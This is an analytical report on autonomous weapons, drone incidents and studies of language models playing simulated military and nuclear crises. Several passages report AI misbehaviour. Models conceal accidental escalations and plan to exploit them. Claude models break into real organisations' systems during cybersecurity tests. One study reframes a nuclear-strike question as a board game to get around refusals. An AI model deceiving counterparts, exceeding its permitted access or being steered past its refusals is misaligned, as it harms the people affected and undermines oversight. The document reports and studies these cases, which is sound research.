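The discussions help to explain the difference. People on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." After the crew's deaths, an army colonel said that the gloves were off. But teams on both sides of the experiment talked mostly about preventing the next attack and protecting America's reputation, and less about revenge. Even the teams that chose strikes tried to limit the damage. One targeted a single missile launcher, and another targeted hangars, where few people were likely to be.

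Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. The officers apparently saw an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious whether or not anyone died.

Real incidents roughly fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Leys compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. Losing a crewed aircraft does not always lead to an attack, though. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States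 sent a large force to the region but did not strike.

The experiments have limits. The players were Americans with military experience, and the politicians who would make the final decision might judge differently. No live opponent answered their moves. Katunia had fired deliberately, so no team had to decide whether the shot was ordered or caused by a fault or a hack.

### The American drone that Iran shot down in 2019

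On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran and called it off less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge. He wrote the next day that a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

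The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. The Forge draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that Iran was willing to shoot because nobody was aboard, and that this misjudgement led to an order to strike and then spread the conflict to computer networks.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different decisions. The absence of a pilot probably made Iran more willing to fire and Trump more willing to hold back. Trump's own words are good evidence for the second effect. But the order to strike had already gone out over the loss of a machine, and restraint depended on Trump reconsidering it in the time that remained, which an automatic reply would not have allowed.

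### Whether the restraint holds when machines choose the reply

In Lin-Greenberg's games, people decided that losing a Predator did not justify a war. A machine would have the advantage of not feeling the anger that the crew's deaths provoked, but it also would not treat a lost drone as a minor matter unless somebody had written this into its rules. Software that responds to every attack with a fixed share of the force it faces, as in the toy model of feedback gain, responds the same way whether the aircraft it lost was a drone or had a crew.

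Engineers could build in this distinction by giving B's drones a rule never to return fire over the loss of another drone, which would stop the chain of events over the strait at its second step. But if A learned of the rule, it could shoot down B's drones one at a time at little risk. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, people were more willing to shoot at a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. He also accepts that repeated losses could bring a harsher response, especially from a state with few drones to spare.

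Some of the restraint in his games was also temporary. One drone team wanted to protect later flights with crewed fighters and threatened to use force if attacked again. If Katunia had fired again, it might have killed a pilot, and the United States would have had to decide whether to carry out its threat.

Automatic retaliation can escalate a conflict if it hits people as well as machines. A drone may be unable to tell whether an enemy aircraft has a crew, and a missile that misses a drone can hit a fishing boat. Players in a RAND wargame found that the first human deaths changed the course of the game. Israel's 2018 clash with Iran began with a drone and led to the loss of a crewed Israeli F-16.

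### Whether cheap losses invite more risk

Lin-Greenberg argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. Leys reached a similar view through a scenario in which an American drone rams a Chinese one to protect a crewed fighter, and both countries respond by sending more uncrewed patrols. He thought such crises might become "more likely but less dangerous".

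The Forge describes the extra confrontations as the greater danger and attributes them to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else (or in this case nobody) bears the consequences. In 2023 a Russian fighter trying to dump fuel on the sensors of an American Reaper drone collided with it over the Black Sea. The Russian commanders probably assumed that the United States would not respond severely to damage to an uncrewed aircraft.

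Much of this disagreement comes from what each side compares drones with. If a drone replaces a crewed plane on a patrol that would have flown anyway, Lin-Greenberg's experiments apply directly, and the drone probably makes the patrol safer. If nobody would have risked a crew on that route, there would have been no flight without the drone, so every incident involving it is an extra one. Iran's armed drone over Israel in 2018 looks like the second case, since Israel's air defences would have made the trip extremely dangerous for a pilot.

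If each of the five steps in the strait example has an even chance of happening, 32 sharp turns a year lead to an average of one retaliation by A. If cheap drones quadruple the number of patrols and encounters, the average rises to four. To bring it back to one, B's leaders would have to bomb the airfield in only one case in eight instead of one in two. Lin-Greenberg's results make a drop that large plausible when people choose the response. If software chooses, the rate depends on its rules, which a rival can't inspect.

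## Simulated crises between AI models

RAND ran its wargame, which had human players, only once. Researchers can have language models play the governments instead and run the same crisis many times to see how often the outcome differs.

### How a language-model wargame works

Each model plays a state and receives a description of that state, its goals and its rivals, followed by a situation such as an invasion or a cyberattack. It picks actions from a list that may range from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A program or another language model works out the consequences, and every player gets an updated description for the next turn. Afterwards, the researchers score the actions for severity.

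Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, which set the pattern for later work. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They scored each nation's escalation, subtracting 2 points for an act of de-escalation and adding 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for a nuclear attack.

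All five models escalated at first, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), but peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Some jumps in escalation were sudden and hard to predict, and most models occasionally produced violent or nuclear outliers. These models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from their scores.

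An average score can hide such outliers. Suppose two models each play the same crisis ten times. One postures three times in every game and scores 12 points per game. The other does nothing in eight games and launches one nuclear attack in each of the other two, so it also averages 12. An opponent could plan around the first model, but whether the second launches a nuclear attack in a given game is a matter of chance.

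Reports that AI is "aggressive" in wargames usually describe its average behavior. A model that always attacks is dangerous but predictable. Chance appears as variation between runs of the same crisis, and miscalculation as the difference between what a model predicts its opponent will do and what the opponent does.

### Models and human experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with national security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that varied by model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they were asked to simulate a discussion among the players or to give a team's decision directly.

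Later papers sometimes overstate this result as proof that models are much more aggressive than people. The models also failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences of the players they were supposed to represent. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that matched human decisions would not capture how weird people are.

### Payne's nuclear crises

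*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises between two rival nuclear powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the games, which lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each a value between −95 and 1,000 that the models could not see.

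In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached level 450, a limited nuclear strike, or went higher. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but the levels above 450 include two threats to attack cities, at 850 and 950, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. At most about one move in nine reached 450 or higher. Only 28 of roughly 650 moves did so and had another turn after them, and the upper limit assumes that both sides also went that high on the last turn of every game.

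No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The mildest move they made was a return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a random accident in the simulation raised it to the maximum. Some of the study's footnotes list these two as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text corrects this. Claude often threatened cities but never went further.

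GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it reached level 450 in one game out of six and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which defeat meant the end of the regime, so the effects of time pressure and higher stakes cannot be separated.

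The rules also encouraged escalation. The player who chose the more severe action gained territory, and a player who gained enough territory won the game. One scenario included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." A model that uses nuclear weapons under these conditions may simply be following its instructions, so the high rates of nuclear use are weak evidence of how the model would advise a real government.

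### The same crisis, run again

Payne's tournament provides little evidence about variation between runs, because the models seldom replayed a scenario against the same opponent. The largest measurement of that variation is in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), who work at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning tools for the Pentagon. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

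In half of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to choose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. A model's five answers all matched for only 43 per cent of these prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The figure was 13 per cent for Gemini and 42 per cent for DeepSeek. For 11 per cent of prompts, a model's answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

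Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature high enough for chance to play a large part. A lower temperature would make the answers more repeatable, but it could also hide how close the decision was, and a slight rewording of the prompt might still reverse it.

Nor does consistency mean caution. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases.

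In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) repeated a single decision 30 times for each of nine models, in three scenarios and four languages. The model advises one side, Alpha, in the last round of a game, when Alpha can destroy its opponent, Beta, without risk of retaliation. When Alpha was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones.

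Touchent then added an instruction telling the model to write out all its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese, with the same English prompt, the rate was 37 per cent. A staff officer could easily add such a line without expecting it to affect the advice.

Four of the other models, including GPT-5.2, were aggressive but fairly predictable, launching in at least 83 per cent of runs in every condition. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when Alpha was losing, in 90 per cent of those runs.

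In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each run, one model controlled all six nations. Each nation took three actions a turn for 14 turns, and longer games like this give small differences more time to grow. At least one nation attacked a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in two-thirds of the LLaMA runs, about a third of the GPT-4o runs and a sixth of the Gemini runs.

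LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Dividing each average by the share of runs with any such strike gives about five strikes per affected run for all three models. The models differed mainly in how often they made any civilian strikes, and runs with one strike tended to have several. This pattern resembles an exchange in which feedback strengthens sharply once one side crosses a threshold, although averages cannot prove that one strike caused the next.

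The harm also grew over time. Drinkall assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These estimates are based on a few historical cases and are useful only for comparison.

A fixed menu does not explain all the variation. Shrivastava and colleagues let five models answer in their own words in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024). All five gave inconsistent advice, and GPT-4's varied the most. The answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, perhaps because such questions have fewer sensible answers.

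Rare outcomes are hard to find by testing. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 2 per cent of runs, five runs have a 90 per cent chance of showing none, and it takes about 150 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. These results also have no human baseline, since nobody has put the same scenarios to groups of officers five times, and the officers might disagree a great deal too.

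### Forecasts and accidents

Payne's games provide the best evidence on misreading, because every model had to state what it expected before it moved.

| Model | Forecasts within 50 points | Average error, in points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 | 8% |

GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, while Gemini overestimated them by 55. Payne thinks Gemini's overestimates may help to explain its aggressive replies. Overestimates also lead to aggressive replies in the toy model of an armed exchange.

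The points are a crude measure. A formal protest scores 3 and a border incursion 50, so a model that predicted a protest but faced an incursion would count as accurate. Near the top of the scale, adjacent steps can be 150 points apart. The large underestimates are therefore more informative than the averages.

In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve. It forecast a nuclear demonstration (250 points), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities (850 points) and won. Claude had noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's caution, but its forecast did not reflect this.

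Payne also built accidental escalation into the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps, and only the model that chose the action learned that the escalation was accidental. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. That number mostly reflects the settings, because with a 10 per cent risk per action, a model that takes 20 such actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident.

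None of the models told its opponent afterwards that the escalation was unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the mistake by appearing more reckless than they were. Their opponents usually attributed the sudden escalation to aggression or bad character, much as country B's ministers might after losing a drone over the strait.

The models may have kept silent about accidents partly because the rules rewarded intimidation and gave neither side a way to prove that an accident had happened. They might admit more accidents in a game where both sides lost heavily from war. The rules are a weaker explanation for why the models misread each other, since an earlier phase of every turn required them to assess how far they could trust their opponent's signals.

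Models can also lose track of the battlefield. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a one-on-one strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. Depending on the model, between about 1 and 9 per cent of actions broke the rules. Some 58 per cent of these came from a wrong picture of the game, as when a model gave an order involving a hidden square or a unit already destroyed. The researchers had also reported a "failure of deterrence", but withdrew the claim when they realised that the game's rules, which kept launches secret, were largely responsible.

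### One model, very different results

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

| Study | The decision | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Last move of a board game, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis of up to 20 turns | 8 of 8 games reached level 450 |
| Payne, without a deadline | A crisis of up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 games reached level 450 |
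| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a state in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Still, the results vary far too widely to say that the model has a natural level of aggression.

The last row is typical of the benchmark. All eight models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and Claude never chose it. The models recommended a nuclear threat much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model. When asked whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, they advised against it at least about 99 per cent of the time.

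In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) also expected escalation but did not find it at first. Their AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and avoided it again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

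League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause the escalation. Two other analysts, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame training texts full of deterrence theory and coercion. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they could not decide between these explanations, and both could be partly right.

The list of actions offered to the models also affects what they choose. Half of the 30 actions in Drinkall's simulations were military strikes, which he says may have encouraged aggression. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 cases. Most of the alternatives the models proposed, on escalation and in the other policy areas, combined existing options or attached conditions to them.

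The name of the country a model is advising can change its advice. In otherwise identical situations, the models in the benchmark chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This could reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test, found a similar difference in one newer Claude model, but not in a larger version.

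If a language model also acts as referee, it can cause escalation by itself. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the referee's wording determines how a player's ambiguous move plays out. A "show of force" might become a patrol in one run and a collision in another.

No one dies in these games, and a model may well recognise that it is in an exercise and play to win. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. This allowed a comparison of all nine models, but it also removed refusal, the most restrained response available. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly avoids claiming that models in such games behave like real states or leaders.

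Variation between runs is better supported than any estimate of average aggression, because it appears when models choose from a menu, when they answer freely and in long simulations. There is less evidence on misreading, and most of it comes from Payne's 21 games.

### Advising a staff and guiding a weapon

None of these experiments shows how two drone patrols over a strait would behave in the first few seconds of an encounter. The recognition software in a drone or gun turret does not reason in text about credibility, and a language model that needs several seconds to answer would be too slow for many of the decisions these weapons make.

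The simulations are more relevant afterwards, when a staff decides how to reply. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models to draft operational plans and test courses of action for American commands in the Pacific and Europe. Suppose country B's officers ask such a tool whether to bomb the airfield that A's drones came from. If it recommends the raid in six runs out of ten, their advice depends on which run they happen to read.

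They could ask the model the same question 20 times within minutes and see how much its answers vary. If the answers differed, they would at least know that the model has no firm basis for its answer. Twenty matching answers would be less reassuring than they look, since all of them could repeat the same misreading.

A person can also reject the advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make such decisions. But in these simulations no one reviewed the model's answers before they were acted on, so the simulations cannot show how often an officer would catch a bad recommendation. If A and B used the same model, its tendency to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack could affect the advice both governments receive.

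## Limits, pauses and agreements meant to contain a machine exchange

A safeguard that prevents one kind of failure may not prevent another. A cap on the number of shots doesn't protect the first aircraft that a drone mistakes for a missile, and human approval doesn't help once a weapon has flown out of radio contact.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and time | A weapon strays, or acts on old orders | It can still hit the wrong target inside the limits |
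| Limit on shots | An exchange grows, or one error repeats | It does not prevent the first wrong shot |
| Automatic pause | Machines react to each other faster than people can follow | The enemy may keep firing |
| Safe default when the link fails | Nobody can call the weapon off | The enemy can trigger the default by jamming |
| Human approval | False alarms and misidentified targets | It takes time, and the person may see only the machine's data |
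| Exercises against varied opponents | Unfamiliar tactics | The enemy's real software stays secret |

### Limits that work without a radio link

Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once an enemy jams a drone, legal responsibility depends only on what people decided before launch. Control also depends only on those decisions.

A limit on shots can work even if only one side adopts it. In the toy model, the exchange grows when both systems overestimate every attack by 10 per cent. If A's system can send at most 100 units per reply, B's replies level off at about 105, because B's system only multiplies the force it faces. The exchange then continues at that level until something else stops it. A could also require its system to wait for a person after three replies, which would limit its total to 300 units. The drawback of a cap is that an enemy who learns of it can attack with 500 units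 and expect only 100 in return.

Time limits on attacks help with ceasefires. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) cites the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after a peace treaty had been signed because the news had not reached them. A drone without a communications link can't be told about a ceasefire either. But if every drone's permission to attack expires 20 minutes after launch, two governments can agree on a ceasefire that starts 20 minutes after the last launch, without contacting any drones.

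Choosing what a drone should do when its link fails is harder. It can fly home, land, circle without firing or carry on. Flying home is the safest choice in a crisis, because the worst result is a wasted patrol. Once fighting starts, commanders will probably choose a less restrictive setting, because jamming could otherwise send their drones home.

Exercises can expose a bad setting before the system is used in battle. The opponents should include people whose only job is to beat the system, since the simulated runner and KataGo both lost to opponents trained against them. Organisers could also introduce a fault without telling the crew. The Gettysburg's crew might have been slower to fire if they had practised with a faulty IFF system.

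### A boundary that failed in 2026

People may also rely on a limit that is not in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions, so no other limit blocked the break-ins.

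Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of the four failures. The fourth dated from January but was not found until August, among records the first search had missed. A search of roughly 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the company's operational security, but also the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models.

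A weapon's boundary could fail in much the same way. If somebody enters the wrong coordinates for a training range, or a spoofed satellite signal shifts a drone's estimate of its position, the software will place the drone inside the boundary when it is outside. A second limit should therefore not depend on the same data. For example, a drone that cruises at 200 kilometres an hour with fuel for half an hour cannot get more than about 100 kilometres from its launch point in still air, even if its boundary or position data is wrong.

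### How much a supervisor can do in six seconds

Human approval can catch errors that nobody foresaw, as it did when officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. But a supervisor has to notice an alert, understand it and act. If noticing takes two seconds and pressing a button takes one, the supervisor has three seconds less than the total response time to understand the alert.

| Situation | Time available | Time left to understand |
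|---|---|---|
| Two drone patrols exchange fire (invented example) | 4 seconds | 1 second |
| A Ukrainian gun crew faces a fast drone | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| The Patriot crew of 2003 tracks the Tornado | about 60 seconds | about 57 seconds |
| Long-range drones approach from 50 kilometres away | 15 minutes | nearly 15 minutes |

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave people either seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly. They chose these limits to put people under pressure, so the figures don't measure how long the task takes. Seven seconds is still more than twice as long as the Ukrainian crew would have to understand the situation.

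The Patriot crew's extra time helped them little, because they had no independent information to check.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

To study automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

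People with a modest background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after its advice. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People also changed their answers slightly more often when the images were harder.

These rates measure how much the advice influenced people, whether or not it was right. With no time limit, people had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, hardly better than tossing a coin. Taking advice may be sensible for someone who is close to guessing, so the experiment is better evidence about who listens to an AI than about who relies on it too much.

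Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. If we count only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjust for differences between the groups, the estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets also took into account how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did.

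The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of these rounds, but that figure is probably much too high. The totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The cadets' result is encouraging, and it is among the few pieces of experimental evidence on people with military training. It doesn't show that the training caused the difference, since the cadets also did much better in the practice rounds (which the researchers adjusted for) and took part three years later. The experiment also could not measure failures to act, which is a more serious gap because the supervisor of an autonomous weapon fails mainly by not pressing a button.

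Better machines may make human supervision worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of over-reliance with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has watched a gun turret make 5,000 correct decisions has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Human approval is a useful safeguard only if it prevents more errors than it adds, and no one has measured in combat whether it does.

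### The rules as they stand

The current American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that replaced a 2012 version. Its stated aim is to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and to complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't do so, it must stop or get the operator's input.

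Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive limited only time, and concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". This is a real safeguard, though the size of the area depends on what the commander intends, and a weapon without a communications link can only stop, since it cannot ask an operator for instructions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. That disagreement matters less for the limits on time and area, because they also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

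No treaty imposes similar limits on other countries. The obvious place to negotiate one was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), and decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

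*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank over the last two days. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". At about half past three on the last morning, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" and the other phrase was removed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

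The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts will keep drafting the text until 2028, and whether it should be legally binding won't be decided until they make a recommendation (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). Løvold, who wants binding rules, thinks their supporters will now have to seek them elsewhere.

Even a binding protocol might have done little to limit exchanges between machines, because the drafts concerned humanitarian law, which governs matters such as the protection of civilians. A drone that obeyed this law could still shoot down another country's drone over a disputed strait.

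### An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems

In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed that agreement in 1972, after their navies had been following and harassing each other's ships. The 1972 agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres, gave the navies ways to announce certain movements, and set up regular consultations. It did not limit how many ships either side could have.

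A version for autonomous systems could include similar rules for drones and uncrewed ships, notice of deployments in disputed areas, and a hotline between the armed forces. Horowitz and Scharre think this would have a big advantage over a limit on autonomy itself, because anyone nearby can see whether a rival's drone keeps its distance, while nobody can inspect its code from outside.

They also describe a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous system fires only if someone has fired at it. This rule could be stable if every country adopted it. In the strait example, A's drone would not have fired at a drone that was only avoiding birds. But the rule depends on detecting shots correctly. If software wrongly registers a shot in one encounter out of 10,000, and patrols meet 100 times a day, a false alarm will occur about once every 100 days. A third party could also provoke return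 fire by faking a missile track.

A minimum distance would give people time to deal with such errors. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes three minutes to cover ten kilometres but less than two seconds to cover 100 metres. The rule would help less against drones that carry missiles, since a missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers ten kilometres in ten seconds.

Horowitz and Scharre consider two further measures. Countries could mark their systems with lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are, but a rival would have to understand the signals and believe them. Countries could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. This would often help most in areas that two countries both claim, but staying away could look like giving up the claim.

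The record of older agreements is mixed. Horowitz and Scharre report that the 1972 agreement has a good reputation for reducing the risk of unintended escalation. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. India and China fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite their own agreements, but both sides generally avoided firearms, as the agreements required, which probably reduced deaths. Limiting the harm from clashes may be a realistic aim for drone agreements too. There was some Chinese interest in similar measures for military AI, at least in 2020, when Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, called for them and cited the 1972 agreement.

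Militaries also abandon rules when obeying them becomes too great a disadvantage. The law before the First World War required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed it to gunfire. Submarines were much more effective when their crews ignored the law, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

### Whether the side that pauses loses

The same problem arises with pauses, since nobody can stop two armies at once, as an exchange stopped traders in 2010.

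In the earlier example of two swarms of 100 drones, a commander who cares only about his own losses should pause if he is more than 80 per cent sure the other side will too.

The answer changes if he also wants to destroy the enemy's drones. If he fires first at an enemy who would have paused, he loses 16 drones and destroys 80. Firing first is worthwhile if he values each enemy drone destroyed at more than a fifth of one of his own. In open war most commanders would accept that trade. In a crisis that neither government wants to turn into a war, destroying 80 drones has little value and could be a disaster.

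Mutual pauses therefore have the best chance before a war starts, after an accidental clash, or when a ceasefire is about to begin. Two countries might agree beforehand that their drones will stop shooting and fly apart for ten minutes after any exchange of fire. Each side could watch the other's drones leave, which should make it easier to reach 80 per cent confidence than a promise would.

Governments are mostly pushing for speed. In June 2026 President Trump directed the American armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A memo set near-term deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Neither step rules out pauses, but an officer who proposes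 slower weapons will have to explain why.

The easiest pause to justify applies only to counterattacks. Guns and interceptors keep shooting at whatever is coming in, while any strike on the other side's territory waits for a person to approve it. If the target is an airfield 50 kilometres away, a one-minute wait turns a 15-minute drone flight into a 16-minute one, and the runway can't move. The wait matters more if the target is a mobile launcher that can leave within that minute. An army could adopt this rule without trusting its enemy to do the same.

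## Does AI reduce the friction of war or move it?

A drone whose permission to attack expires after 20 minutes needs no recall order, but somebody has to choose the time limit, enter it and test that the software enforces it. The army has replaced one difficulty with another, which may or may not leave it with less friction overall. American officers were already arguing about this question in the 1990s, when the new technology was sensors and computer networks.

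### The case for less friction

Clausewitz traced friction to the individuals in every battalion, and machines lack several of their weaknesses. *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (Lowy Institute, 2026) gives the usual argument for autonomous weapons, that a machine never tires and is unaffected by rage or a wish for revenge. In an 1812 essay, Clausewitz listed eight sources of friction, including the tendency to abandon a good plan at the sight of a real battlefield, which software does not share (Watts, *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, 2004).

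Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024), in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, extend the argument to strategy. They call AI "immune to fear and favor" and think it could make decisions more objective, although they consider human subjectivity essential to the responsible use of force. They seem right about fear, but AI's immunity to favour is more doubtful because the language models in the CSIS and Scale AI benchmark chose a nuclear threat or strike three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States.

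Armies can also search far more of the battlefield than before. Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Schmidt, a former head of Google, write that Russian units in Ukraine are under constant observation. They add that both armies' communications are prone to disruption, which limits how much sensor data they can share. According to Watts, Israel intended its early battlefield drones to find targets but gained most from tracking its own units, which were often not quite where they had reported.

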